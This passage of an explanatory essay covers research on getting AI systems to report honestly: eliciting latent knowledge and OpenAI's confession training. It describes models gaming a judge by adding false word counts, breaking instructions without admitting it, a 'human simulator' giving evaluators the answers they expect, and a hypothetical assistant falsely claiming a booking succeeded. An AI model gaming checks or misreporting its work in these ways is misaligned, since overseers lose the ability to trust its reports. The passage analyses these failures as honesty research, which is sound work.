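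Even with the right values, scoring a clip correctly during training requires knowing what happened in it. The evaluator can't supply that information, but the AI system might have it.

### Asking the model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things its evaluators cannot see. In the paper's example, an AI system guarding a diamond predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage they like best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent the theft, but the people see only what looks like the diamond.

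The obvious remedy is to train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in simple cases where people know the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones. But two strategies would give the same answers in the simple cases. A "direct translator" reports what the system's own model of the world implies, so it would report a theft even if the footage didn't show it. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the footage, so it would not report that theft.

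If the people who label the simple cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those ten labels, while the human simulator can match all 1,000. Training rewards the answer that the evaluator expects, so a report judged by the same evaluator can have the same flaw that it was meant to correct.

ARC, the research centre that published the problem, called it unsolved in the worst case. ARC could describe a situation, for every training method it had considered, in which the model would give a plainly wrong answer despite having the information to answer correctly. It added that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

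OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a shortcut does not lower the reward for the main answer, so the model has no reason to hide the shortcut to protect that reward.

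In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure counts all responses, including those that followed the instructions. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit more than a fifth of them. The tests did not necessarily pressure the model to lie about its misbehaviour, so they may overstate how honest it would be under such pressure.

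Another experiment used a judge known to be bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which sometimes fooled the judge. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model reported nearly every failure.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's chances of success to explain why it might cheat on a task and then admit it. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, cheating has the higher expected reward. Once the model has cheated, admitting it is easy, and the judge can easily check a specific admission. An honest confession then has the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

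This explanation also suggests that confessions could fail when the judge can't check them. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that it has booked a ticket when the booking tool has failed, and the judge can't see the tool's output. If the judge accepts a false report of success 95% of the time but an honest admission only 90% of the time, training favours the lie. In the sentence-length task, by contrast, the judge had the whole text and could check the length of any sentence the confession identified.

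OpenAI reports that most missed confessions happened because the model was confused, for example when it had not realised that it had made a mistake. Confessions would therefore not reveal errors that neither the model nor the evaluator can recognise. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might also answer the questions in the confession report honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

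Confessions reveal misbehaviour but do not prevent it, because the main answer keeps whatever reward the shortcut earned. A developer could remove that reward whenever the model confesses, but that would penalise the model for being honest. Using confessions to find and fix weaknesses in the evaluation is safer. Cursor made this kind of fix after it discovered Composer's invalid tool calls.
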